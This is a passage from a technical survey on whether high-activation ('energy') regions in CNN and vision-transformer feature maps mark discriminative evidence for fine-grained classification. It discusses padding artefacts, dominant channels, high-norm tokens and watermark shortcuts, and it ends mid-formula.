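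Comparing search results isolates the effect of selection more cleanly. Pooling only the selected location vectors, instead of all of them, raises mean average precision from 57.5% to 59.7% on birds, from 70.0% to 74.9% on dogs, from 47.4% to 53.3% on aircraft and from 34.9% to 38.2% on cars. It also improves results on flowers and pets. This is decent evidence for the weakest reading of the assumption, that high-energy regions contain the object.

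Energy is less useful for telling similar classes apart. SCDA's failed searches tend to return images that differ from the query only in tiny details. Whitening the image vectors, a step DFL-CNN also uses, raised the score of an extended version of SCDA from 40.1% to 50.1% on cars and from 54.5% to 59.0% on aircraft, but lowered it from 75.0% to 71.6% on dogs. At least for cars and aircraft, the dominant activation patterns don't seem to be the ones that best separate vehicle models.

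As a classifier, SCDA scores 80.5% on birds, 85.9% on cars and 79.5% on aircraft after fine-tuning. The bilinear CNN, which combines features from two networks at every location and discards none of the locations, scores 84.0%, 91.3% and 83.9%, so removing the background evidently does not make up for weaker features.

### Ranking part windows by activation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-branch and Multi-scale Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, bring SCDA's procedure into the training of a classifier called MMAL-Net. It uses a ResNet-50 and works at three levels of detail:

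1. The network classifies the full 448 × 448 image.
2. It sums the channels in each of two late layers, thresholds both maps at their means and keeps the locations that pass in both. It crops the image to a box around the object and enlarges the crop to 448 × 448.
3. On the 14 × 14 grid for this crop, it slides windows of various sizes, from 3 × 5 to 7 × 10 locations, and scores each by its average channel sum. Non-maximum suppression leaves seven windows: two small, three medium and two large. The network classifies each one as a separate image.

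The three branches share weights, and the training loss is the sum of their losses. A small window centred on a peak tends to have higher average energy than a large one, so picking a fixed number of windows from each size range ensures that larger windows are also chosen.

MMAL-Net scores 89.6% on CUB-200-2011, 95.0% on Stanford Cars and 94.7% on FGVC-Aircraft. A plain ResNet-50 scores 84.5% on CUB-200-2011. On the same dataset, MMAL-Net's best accuracy is 85.0% without the object branch and 87.3% without the part branch. The part windows therefore add 2.3 points, even though MMAL-Net uses them only in training and classifies a test image from the object crop alone.

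Zhang, Li and colleagues treat windows with higher average activation as more informative. They support this with pictures in which the top windows usually fall on the bird's head and then its body. But any set of enlarged windows would train the network on finer detail at several scales, and they don't report a run with randomly placed windows. As with DFL-CNN, part of the gain might not come from choosing windows by activation.

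Zhang, Li and colleagues' most useful result for the assumption shows how the activations change during training. With a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the object box was right for 65.0% of birds. This rose to 85.1% after one iteration of training on birds, but fell to 71.1% with further training. They attribute the fall to the network concentrating more and more on the most distinctive region to improve its accuracy.

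This fits Wang and colleagues' pictures and has the advantage of covering a whole dataset. It also suggests that activation outlines the object best early in training and may pick out distinctive parts better later. However, a worse box doesn't prove that activation picks out distinctive parts better. Activation could have narrowed to the head because heads distinguish the species, or because every bird has one in plain view.

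Another method counts the active channels at each location instead of adding their values. In *Unsupervised Part Mining for Fine-grained Image Classification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) take 1,024 channels from two layers of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They mark the locations where each channel is stronger than the mean of the positive activations. For birds, they keep locations marked by at least 7% of the channels. They then divide the largest connected group of these locations into four clusters and crop a square around the centre of each.

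A channel adds at most one to the count, however strong it is, so a few large channels can't dominate the map as they can dominate energy. The count uses Kalantidis and colleagues' guess about jointly active channels. On birds, adding the object crop to the full image raised a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.4%, and adding the four parts raised it to 85.4%. Again, most of the improvement comes from the object.

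### Scoring regions with the classifier

The main alternative to activation strength is to ask how well a region supports a class. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate for Fine-grained Classification*, train one part of their network, NTS-Net, to score regions and another to classify them. The scores must put the regions in the same order as the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If $I$ is a region's score and $C$ is that probability, the loss is

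$$L = \sum_{C_i < C_s}\max\bigl(0,\; 1-(I_s-I_i)\bigr)$$

If one region has a probability of 0.8 and another 0.3, the pair adds to the loss unless the first region's score is at least 1 higher than the second's. At test time the true class is unknown, so NTS-Net picks the regions with the highest learned scores.

A high-energy region doesn't necessarily help distinguish similar classes. For example, a wheel that supports every car model equally can have high energy without raising the probability of the right model.

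NTS-Net with four regions scores 87.5% on birds. Without feedback from the region classifier it scores 83.3%, below the 84.5% of a plain ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues suggest that the untrained scorer proposes nearly random regions, which don't help. But removing the feedback also removes some training of the shared layers, so the drop isn't clean evidence that the choice of region matters. Those layers contribute too, because the full method still beats the plain ResNet-50, at 85.3%, when the final classifier receives no regions.

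Shen and Liu (2018), in *Generating Attention from Classifier Activations for Fine-grained Recognition*, apply 16 linear classifiers at every location. Their map's value at each location is the highest output for any fine-grained class, so the map isn't tied to one class, but it does use the classes' weights. They turn the map into a mask and train the classifiers to predict the image's class inside the mask and "background" outside it. They argue that grouping activations without labels separates the search for regions from recognition, and may therefore give worse regions for recognition.

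Classifier output can also mislead, because a local classifier can be confident and wrong. Shen and Liu assume that a high probability marks a useful region, but note that this "does not always hold true" and that many predictions inside the mask may be incorrect early in training.

They also report an experiment that helps separate the effect of good regions from the effect of good training. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 84.0% on birds. Training it on the crops their method chose and averaging its predictions over three scales raises this to 85.1%. Their full method scores 87.9%, so less than a third of the improvement carries over when another network uses the same crops.

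Chou, Lin and Kao (2022), in *A Novel Plug-in Module for Fine-Grained Visual Classification*, also classify every location and keep those with the highest class probability. They reason that background patches appear under many labels, so the classifier learns to give them nearly equal probabilities for all classes. A further loss pushes predictions at the discarded locations towards equal probabilities. With Swin-T, a transformer, their method reaches 92.8% accuracy on CUB-200-2011.

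The confident locations contain more information about the species, but not all of it. Chou and colleagues selected 256 of the 2,304 locations in the first block of layers and fewer in the next three. In each block, predictions from the selected locations were right for about 92% of birds, and predictions from the discarded ones were right for 50% to 81%. This may be partly because a transformer mixes information between locations. Accuracy from the discarded locations fell to about 10% only when they kept most of the grid and discarded the least confident locations.

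Selection itself made little difference to the final accuracy. Adding the selector raised it by 0.1 points, and adding the module that combines the selected features raised it by another 0.7. Keeping every location in all four blocks gave 92.3%, compared with 92.8% for the best selection.

A middle course is to keep the activation map but learn which channels to include. In *A Fine-Grained Recognition Model based on Discriminative Region Localization* (February 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a fully connected layer to rank the channels and build the map from the most important ones. They then use this map to crop and erase parts of the training images. Their model reaches 88.9% on birds, 94.7% on cars and 93.3% on aircraft.

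Class activation maps are another option, but *Region-CAM* (2025) points out that they tend to cover only part of large objects and to spread onto the background around small ones.

### Does the scoring rule matter?

Six of these methods have results for a ResNet-50 classifier on the same three datasets.

| Method | How it scores regions | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Aircraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
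| Unsupervised part mining | Number of strongly active channels | 85.4 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| DFL-CNN | Energy, for the starting patches only | 87.4 | 93.1 | 91.7 |
| NTS-Net | Learned match to classifier confidence | 87.5 | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| Shen and Liu | Highest local class output | 87.9 | 94.1 | 92.1 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Activation of learned channels | 88.9 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| MMAL-Net | Average channel sum | 89.6 | 95.0 | 94.7 |

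MMAL-Net, which uses raw activation throughout, has the highest accuracy on all three, ahead of the model from 2026. This counts against the view that activation is a poor way to choose regions, but the table can't show which scoring rule is best because the methods also differ in their loss functions, crop sizes and number of branches. Differences in pretraining can have just as large an effect. Chou and colleagues raised the accuracy of a plain ResNet-50 on birds from 84.5% to 88.2%, without selecting any regions, by starting from a network trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

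Zhu (2026), in *CLIP-Guided Label-Free Discriminative Region Scoring for Fine-Grained Classification*, compares scoring rules while holding nearly everything else constant. Zhu takes random crops of each image and encodes each crop as a vector with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. A linear classifier then receives the vector for the whole image together with a combined vector for the crops. Every CLIP vector has length 1, so energy does not affect the comparison.

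| What the classifier receives | Accuracy on birds (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole image only | 45.6 |
| Whole image and the average of all random crops | 62.5 |
| Whole image and the five crops most similar to the predicted class's name | 65.4 |
| The same, after subtracting similarity to rival classes | 65.6 |

On birds, random crops without any scoring account for 16.9 points of the improvement, and the best of these scoring rules adds another 3.1. Birds are an extreme case: on flowers, pets, cars and aircraft, unscored crops add 0.6 to 3.0 points and scoring adds a further 1.5 to 2.8. Still, a method that adds well-chosen crops to a classifier can owe much of its gain to having crops at all, so it is unclear how much DFL-CNN and MMAL-Net gain from choosing them well.

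Subtracting the rivals helps less than one might expect, apparently because CLIP often predicts the wrong class. Zhu also tried subtracting only the closest rival. With CLIP's own prediction as the target class, this was slightly worse than plain similarity on all five datasets. With the true class as the target, it was better on four of them, by as much as 5 points on aircraft, although choosing crops with the true class gives away part of the answer. A margin is less useful when it is computed for the wrong class. Energy at least avoids this problem because it doesn't need a class.

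That independence explains most of the remaining uses of raw activation. DFL-CNN uses energy before its filters have learned anything about the classes, and SCDA uses channel sums in searches where no classifier for those classes exists. In 2026, PENet+ still used average absolute activation to show where a steganalysis network responds. MMAL-Net instead scores windows by activation because doing so adds no trainable weights. It takes 1.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.6 for NTS-Net, but much of that saving comes from classifying a single object crop instead of combining features from four regions.

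## Energy that comes from position, scale or architecture

Choosing patches by energy makes sense if strong activation is a response to something in the picture, but a location can also have high energy because it lies at the edge of the grid or because one channel has a much larger range than the others.

### Zeros at the border

A 3 × 3 filter centred on a corner cell covers four cells of the grid and five positions outside it. Most CNNs fill those five positions with zeros, which keeps the output grid the same size as the input grid. This zero padding can change the filter's response even when the picture is blank, because the zeros remove some terms from the sum.

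The effect appears in a one-dimensional example where three successive layers apply the same filter of width 3 to a row of eight cells that all equal 1. Each layer adds a zero at each end of the row before filtering and applies ReLU afterward.

| Layer | Filter (−1, 3, −1) | Filter (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
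| 2 | 5, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 5 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| 3 | 15, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, 0, 15 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

On a row of ones, the filter (−1, 3, −1) gives −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 in the middle. At the left end, a zero replaces one neighbour, so the response is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2. Each further layer increases the difference, and after three layers the ends are 15 times as strong as the middle. The filter (1, 1, 1) adds its neighbours, so it responds less at the ends, and the row comes to peak in the centre. With either filter, the disturbance moves inwards by one cell per layer. If the padding repeated the nearest cell's value instead, every row would stay constant.

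In a deep network, padding affects most locations in the final feature map. Each location in VGG-16's final 7 × 7 grid has a receptive field 212 pixels wide, so in a 224-pixel image only the central location's receptive field fits inside the picture. The other 48 include padding, though for many of them its influence is probably small.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, noticed the problem in a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next. The main difference between the frames was a small vertical shift. To separate the effect of position from that of image content, they fed the network an all-zero input and averaged each layer's activations over its filters, a common variant of energy.

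The first layer's map was uniform because each filter output only its bias, the fixed value added to every response. The second layer's map was uniform except for a one-pixel frame, which was lower on the left and higher on the other three sides. The frame grew thicker and more uneven with depth, and from about the eighth layer lines began to spread inwards. Similar lines appeared in the maps for real street scenes.

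The lines also raised the detector's "background" score and lowered its "traffic light" score along a band near the top of the image. A light inside that band scored only 7%, but moving the picture up or down made it detectable again. The output therefore depends on these activations, even though they aren't evidence of anything in the scene.

The zero-input test works on any CNN and shows which locations to distrust. But subtracting its result from an image's energy map wouldn't remove the padding artefact exactly, because ReLU and later filters mix the effect of the padding with the response to the image.

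### Uneven padding and its remedies

Part of the problem comes from the usual image size. Suppose a layer halves the grid by moving a filter of width 3 two cells at a time. Adding a zero at each end of a 224-cell row makes it 226 cells long, and the last window covers cells 223 to 225 of the padded row. The filter uses the zero on the left but never reaches the one on the right. The same happens vertically, so during training the added zeros enter only at the top and left, and some filters become lopsided.

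ResNets and MobileNets have five such layers. The padding is even in all of them only if the input's width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225 instead of the usual 224. When Alsallakh and colleagues added one row and one column of constant pixels and retrained five networks, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points in each (from 75.65% to 76.01% for ResNet-50). The final grid also grew from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8, so even padding may not account for the whole gain. VGG's pooling layers use no padding, so its filters stay fairly symmetric, although its convolutions still add zeros on all four sides.

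A more general remedy is mirror padding, which fills the border with nearby values from the feature map. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained the traffic-light detector with it, average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0%, with a 50% overlap required for a box to count as correct. Average precision summarises how many lights a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. Classifying ImageNet photographs is less sensitive to the border because the objects mostly lie away from it.

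Zero padding remains the usual choice, partly because it can make training and inference up to 50% faster. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) reports that networks with constant padding score better when the test images come from the same source as the training images. It estimates that 1% to 3% of a network's complexity is devoted to the edge of the image, and that most networks trained with constant padding probably contain units that respond to the padding.

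Someone who only wants a better energy map can leave out the outermost locations. This removes only 7% of the locations on a 56 × 56 grid, but on a 7 × 7 grid it removes 24 of 49, along with any part of the object that lies there.

### Edge units in a model of mouse vision

Padding can produce a population of strong but uninformative units. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a network whose early stage is a ten-layer convolutional encoder and which predicts from video how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond. They showed the network moving stripes, lines and dots, and recorded 2,000 units in each layer they examined. Their sampling favoured units with strong responses, much as an energy ranking does.

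In the encoder's eighth layer, one group of units responded strongly to every stimulus, with little preference for any pattern or direction of movement. Bertram and colleagues found no such group in the mouse's retina or cortex. They traced the group to padding at the edges of the feature maps. When they sampled only from the central regions, the group disappeared, and so did a rise in activity that had occurred with all the stimuli. They found a similar group in a second convolutional model of mouse vision.

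A unit that responds equally to everything can't help distinguish stimuli, so high activation in these units was not discriminative evidence. This activation also seems to have had little effect on the model's predictions. Bertram and colleagues report that an attention layer in the next stage can filter out the artefacts. A later convolution brings them back, but the final stage uses only central units.

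They nevertheless kept the edge units in their main analysis because the artefacts are part of how the network normally operates. That is reasonable for describing the network's activity, but someone using activation to find informative places should leave the edge units out.

### Energy at the centre

Zero padding can also favour the middle of the image, as it does with the filter (1, 1, 1). *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) shows that a network can learn a preference for the centre from padding alone. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so it cannot tell the centre from any other place without some cue from the border. The paper trains convolutional models to output a central square from inputs unrelated to that target. With padding, all the models learned a map biased towards the centre.

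Ordinary classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Coloring Deep CNN Layers with Activation Hue Loss*, Bouchard, Ben Lazreg and Toews (2023) ran photographs of everyday objects and animals from the Caltech 101 dataset through several networks trained on ImageNet, and mapped the squared energy of the last spatial layer. In each network, energy was highest around the centre and fell off roughly symmetrically.

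They then looked at where the class information was. They took each image's 49 location vectors from a 1,920-channel layer of the CNN DenseNet-201 and found the ten most similar vectors among labelled images in memory. They scaled every vector to length 1 first, so energy did not affect the matching.

Matches from the same class clustered near the centre but were offset to one side, in a direction consistent for each class. Matches from unrelated classes were scattered around the periphery. In these images, energy therefore indicates fairly well whether the centre matters more than the periphery, but not which side of the centre matters more.

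Bouchard and colleagues caution that photographs in ImageNet and Caltech 101 usually have the object in the middle, which may explain part of the pattern. If it explains the whole pattern, the central energy is a correct response to the images rather than an artefact. Averaging maps over such datasets can't settle the question, because the object's position nearly coincides with the centre of the grid.

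Moving the object is a better test. If the energy moves with the object from the centre of the photograph to a corner, it comes from the object. Any excess that stays in the centre comes from the network. Alsallakh and colleagues ran a similar test, placing a traffic light at many positions and measuring detection scores.

One possible correction is to divide each location's energy by its average over many images. The map then shows where energy is unusually high for that position, so a strong response in a corner stands out more. However, the correction also removes useful information about where photographers tend to put their subjects. For a dataset of centred birds, it could easily make the map worse at finding the bird.

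### A few large channels

Energy is the sum of squared channel values, so a channel with a large range counts for far more than the others. If 511 channels each have a value of 1 at some location and one more channel has a value of 50, that channel supplies 2,500 of the 3,011 units of energy, or 83%. An energy map dominated by one channel in this way is close to a map of a single filter's response.

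How the large channel distorts the energy map depends on whether its value varies across locations. If it equals 50 everywhere, the locations keep their ranking, but the contrast between them nearly disappears. Two locations whose other channels give energies of 10 and 5 end up at 51.0 and 50.2. If the channel is large in only some locations, those locations will usually rank first, almost regardless of the other 511 channels.

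Some channels in trained networks have much larger values than the rest. *PKD* (2022), which distils large object detectors into smaller ones, shows a feature map in which channel 210 is far larger than any other. When distillation uses the squared difference between teacher and student features, these large values can dominate the training signal, just as they can dominate energy.

The problem seems to be worse in some architectures. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) finds that a few channels dominate the activations in the deeper layers of ResNets, while VGG's activations are spread almost evenly in every layer. It attributes much of the difference to residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, plausibly because a channel that is already large passes straight to the next block and can grow further there. DFL-CNN's energy maps come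 from a VGG, so they should be less affected than MMAL-Net's channel sums, which come from a ResNet. However, MMAL-Net sums the activations without squaring them, which reduces the effect.

A channel with large values isn't necessarily important, since rescaling a channel can leave every class score unchanged. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, where a few channels reached exceptionally large values at every patch of every image. These values grew with depth and over training. Deleting the channels from the trained model made no significant difference to its performance, but penalising them during training made the model worse. They therefore seem to help the model learn even though they carry little information afterwards.

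### What normalisation and whitening lose

The simplest remedy divides each channel by its standard deviation $\sigma_c$, measured over many images, before computing the length:

$$E_{\text{norm}} = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\frac{x_c}{\sigma_c}\right)^2}$$

As in batch normalisation, the channel's scale cancels, so rescaling no longer affects the map.

Normalising each channel by its standard deviation also discards any meaning in the original scales. If training made a channel large because the classifier relies on it, normalisation puts it on the same scale as a channel that hardly matters. A channel that is almost always near zero has a tiny standard deviation, so dividing by it can turn faint noise into a bright spot.

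Many normalisation methods also subtract the channel's mean, so the absence of a common feature can add as much energy as a strong response to it. In a channel with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 8 becomes 2 and a value of 0 becomes −2, and both add 4 to the squared energy. An empty patch of sky can therefore have high energy.

Whitening also corrects for channels that vary together. With $\mu$ as the mean location vector and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of channels varies together, the length after whitening is

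$$E_{\text{white}} = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Ten channels that all respond to wheels add ten terms to ordinary energy, but after whitening they count for little more than one.

The drawback of whitening is that energy then measures how unusual a location is instead of how strongly it responds. Suppose two channels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. After subtracting the mean, the vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a length of 2.8. Whitening changes the lengths to 2.1 and 8.9, because the two channels rarely take such different values. The difference could come from a distinctive marking on a bird, but it could equally come from an odd branch or noise.

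Whitening also needs a lot of data. With 512 channels, $\Sigma$ has 131,328 separate entries to estimate, and errors in the directions with the least variation affect the result most. In SCDA's image searches, whitening improved results for cars and aircraft but worsened them for dogs, so it isn't a safe default even with plenty of data.

For DINOv3's oversized channels, Siméoni and colleagues recommend the model's own final layer normalisation, and batch normalisation or principal component analysis for features from earlier layers. Layer normalisation would remove the differences in energy that an energy map is meant to show, along with the dominant channel. At each location, it subtracts the mean of the channel values and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every location's vector the same length before the learned channel scales are applied.

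### Spikes in image generators

Normalisation inside a network can create high energy. StyleGAN, a convolutional network that generates pictures, often produced blobs that looked like water droplets. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) found them in the network's intermediate feature maps even when they were not visible in the final picture. The blobs first appeared at a resolution of about 64 × 64, were present in every channel and grew stronger in later layers.

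The paper attributes the droplets to a step that normalises each channel separately within an image, which can destroy the information in the channels' relative sizes. Its hypothesis is that one very strong spike lets the generator control the size of the signal everywhere else. For example, in a 64 × 64 channel whose values have a standard deviation of 1, adding a single spike of 640 raises the standard deviation to about 10. Normalisation then makes the other 4,095 values about ten times smaller. The spike has by far the most energy in the channel, but its function is to scale the other values. Removing the normalisation step eliminated the droplets completely, which supports the explanation.

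*Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (Loos and Linhardt, 2025) reports outliers of unknown cause in Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The versions studied use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid and then enlarges it, with shortcuts between the two halves. It combines convolutional layers with attention layers, which let distant locations exchange information.

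Loos and Linhardt passed 500 ImageNet photographs, with a little noise added, through the models and mapped the L2 norm of the feature vector at every location. Some maps contained small groups of neighbouring locations, mostly 2 × 2, with unusually high norms and very similar vectors. These groups didn't appear to reflect only the local image content. Loos and Linhardt labelled them by hand in one of the upsampling blocks, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD-1.5) about 25% of the images had at least one group.

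Excluding the border wouldn't remove these anomalies, because they also occur away from it and can fall on a centred object. For a given image they stayed in the same place across layers, so comparing layers wouldn't reveal them either. But they moved when the noise level or the model changed, so one could map the same photograph at several noise levels and trust only the regions that stay bright. This is less useful for an ordinary classifier, which has no noise level to vary.

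Loos and Linhardt suggest that the anomalies might store information about the whole image, but they leave the cause open. Because the U-Net contains attention layers, the result doesn't show that a purely convolutional classifier would develop the same outliers. Separately, vectors at corner locations resembled one another regardless of what the image showed there. To check this, Loos and Linhardt compared vectors for the same image content at a corner and elsewhere. Similarity was higher at the corners in several layers, while the results for borders in general were inconclusive.

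### Vision transformers and registers

The idea of outliers as storage comes from research on vision transformers. These models cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token. Through attention, a token can hold information that has little to do with its own patch. Most of these models also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the final prediction.

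*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found tokens with very high norms in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They tended to occur in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. A patch's position and pixels were harder to predict from these tokens than from others, but these tokens held more information about the image as a whole. The paper proposes that the model reuses redundant patches for internal computation.

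The remedy is to add registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and can serve as that working space. Siméoni and colleagues saw high-norm patches in the sky and other plain areas when they scaled DINOv3 up to 7 billion parameters. Adding four registers removed these patches and changed ImageNet accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.6%, so the model recognised images just as well without them. Registers normally require retraining, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the high norms and edits their activations to get a similar effect.

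*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) checked five of the original claims on a wider range of models. Attention maps, which appear in the table, show how much weight a model gives each patch.

| Original claim | Result of the reassessment |
|---|---|
| Artefacts in attention maps are high-norm tokens | Holds for the largest DINOv2 but not in general: some artefacts have ordinary norms |
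| Large models develop high-norm tokens | Upheld, but many smaller models develop them too |
| They occur where patches resemble their neighbours | Upheld for three standard transformers, but not for designs that shrink the grid in stages |
| They hold little local and more global information | Mostly upheld for standard transformers, mixed for the staged designs |
| Registers remove them without loss of accuracy | Upheld for DINOv2, the only family with register versions to test |

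Baxevanakis and colleagues tested for global information by training a linear classifier to recognise the image from a single token. In the largest DINOv2, accuracy was 50.0% with an ordinary token and 68.3% with a high-norm token. This fits the assumption that higher-energy locations are more informative for classification, but the information isn't about those locations. For example, an energy map would highlight a patch of sky if its token held a summary of a dog elsewhere in the picture. A method that cropped that patch and classified it separately would get only the sky.

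The reassessment doesn't test any plain convolutional network, so it provides no direct evidence on whether CNNs have the same outliers. The nearest cases are the two transformers that shrink the grid in stages, Swin and PVT. In Swin, high-norm tokens formed coherent regions and were slightly better than ordinary tokens for classification (76.2% against 74.1%). In PVT, which contains convolutions, they were worse (63.5% against 69.3%).

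The grid position of PVT's high-norm tokens could also be predicted from the tokens themselves with 100% accuracy, against 37.8% for ordinary tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the model's strong encoding of position to its convolutions. High-norm tokens make up 2% of the total, which is about one per image on a 7 × 7 grid. The score would also be perfect if these tokens always occurred at the same place in the grid, as they would if padding caused them.

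## Energetic content that does not separate the classes

Even without any effects from padding, oversized channels or outlier tokens, energy could still be high in the wrong places, because networks often respond strongly to image content that doesn't help identify the class. Energy also leaves out some evidence, because a filter can inform the decision by not responding.

### Parts that every class has

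Content that adds the same amount to every class's logit does not change the softmax probabilities. A part that every class shares can therefore have the highest energy in the image and still contribute nothing to the margin against any rival, as the wheel did in the two-class car example.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) subtracts each channel's average output weight over all classes before computing contributions, so that a part found in every class counts for nothing. But many parts belong to only some classes. Suppose a network classifies two car models and two dog breeds, and its wheel channel has a weight of 3 for each car and −1 for each dog. The average is 1, so the adjusted weights are 2 for each car and −2 for each dog. The wheel still counts as evidence for both cars, which is right when the alternative is a dog, but it doesn't help tell one car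 from the other.

Recognition methods that first locate parts, such as a bird's head, and then compare them have a reason to represent shared parts strongly. Wang and colleagues describe a conflict in these methods. Heads are easier to find if they produce similar features in every species, but that similarity makes the species harder to tell apart.

DFL-CNN, Wang and colleagues' own network, avoids the first step but not the whole problem, since one of its filters responds to licence plates. They suggest that common patterns like this, and similar patches on related car models such as the Audi A4 and A6, may explain why photographs of one model also activate some filters belonging to others.

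A shared part can still contain the evidence, though. Every car has headlights, but the Volkswagen Beetle's have a distinctive shape. We can split the location vector of a headlight into a component $m$ that all headlights produce and a component $d$ that reflects the shape. If the two are at right angles and both classes give $m$ the same weight, then

$$E = \sqrt{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2}, \qquad (w_A - w_B)\cdot x = (w_A - w_B)\cdot d$$

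If $m$ has length 10 and $d$ has length 2, the energy is 10.2. Removing the distinctive shape would lower the energy by only 2%, to 10, but would reduce the margin contribution to zero. An energy map would highlight both headlights about equally, so a headlight that is bright on the map doesn't show that its shape identifies the model.

Class activation maps have the same weakness, but Finer-CAM can correct it by subtracting the evidence for a competing class. Zhang and colleagues note that subtracting a small fraction of that evidence shows the object's outline, while subtracting a large fraction shows the details that distinguish it. An energy map can't be corrected this way because it has no competing class to subtract.

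### Several objects in one photograph

In a made-up example, a network with one channel for fur and one for metal classifies a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle. Its output weights for fur and metal are (1, −0.5) for "dog" and (−0.5, 1) for "bicycle".

| Location | Location vector | Energy | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | −3 |
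| Bicycle | (0, 6) | 6 | −3 | 6 |

Suppose an energy map has two equally bright regions, one of which is strong evidence against the label "dog". We can't tell which one from the map, because it depends only on the length of the feature vector at each location. A class activation map separates the two because it also depends on each vector's direction.

Different locations in the feature map of a real photograph can yield different class predictions. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) applied the final linear layer of a ResNet-50 to the feature vector at each location separately, giving each location its own predicted class. On 5,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 59.9% of these local predictions were wrong. The figure was 27.0% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

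Many of the wrong locations presumably lie on background, and some of the errors must be confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Still, in a network with 1,000 classes, a location chosen without regard to class may well support a class other than the label. Xiang and colleagues don't report whether high-energy locations were right more often than the rest, which would have directly tested the proxy.

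### Watermarks and other shortcuts

A shortcut is something that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the object. A well-documented example is in ImageNet, where some photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a widely used VGG-16 that relies on these watermarks to predict "carton". Many of these photographs also have a web address or a date in the bottom-right corner. The network probably didn't learn to use those, because the usual preprocessing crops out the corners.

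*A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) tested the effect of a transparent watermark by adding it to the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, so the watermark changed the prediction for at least a quarter of the photographs. The average drop across models was 10.7 points.

The effect extends beyond cartons. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, placed seven random characters at a random position in each of 998 photographs and compared the outputs of 20 ImageNet networks with and without them. Chinese characters affected classes unrelated to writing, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to them. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had a weaker effect, mainly on classes where one expects text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

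If a classifier associates a watermark with cartons, a high-energy region over the watermark correctly shows what the output depends on, but it contains no part of a carton. The watermark is discriminative evidence in a photograph of a carton, because it raises the true class's score relative to its rivals, but in a photograph of a dog it is evidence for the wrong class. The energy map highlights the watermark in the same way in both cases, so a user would need to recognise the watermark as irrelevant.

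It is less certain whether watermarks have high energy. Bykov and colleagues also examined the channels just before the output layer, averaging each one over the image. In DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, several channels separated watermarked from clean photographs almost perfectly. But a channel scores just as high on their measure if it reliably responds less to a watermark, and a reliable response can still be weak.

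Another of their experiments suggests that a watermark could influence the prediction without standing out on an energy map. They trained a new output layer on DenseNet-161's features for a different dataset. Leaving out the 0.5% of channels most sensitive to watermarks greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy. If so few channels account for much of that dependence, their responses may add little to a sum over all channels.

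### Rewarding concentrated maps

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, try to prevent shortcuts by rewarding class activation maps that have a certain shape. They work with datasets in which a few common classes have most of the photographs. If the handful of speedboat photographs all show open sea, the sea is an easier cue to learn than the boat. Their method, SRCD, assumes that the network has learned better cues for the common classes. For each training image from a rare class, it does the following:

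1. Find the three common classes that the network considers most probable, and compute each one's class activation map for the image. Scale every map to add up to 1.
2. Score each map by its concentration minus its fragmentation.
3. Average the three maps, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The result is the teacher map.
4. Add a loss that pulls the rare class's own map towards the teacher map. The rarer the class, the stronger the pull.

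For a map $M$ with $N$ locations, the two parts of the score are

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \lVert M\rVert_1/\lVert M\rVert_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}, \qquad \text{fragmentation} = \sum_{u \sim v} (M_u - M_v)^2$$

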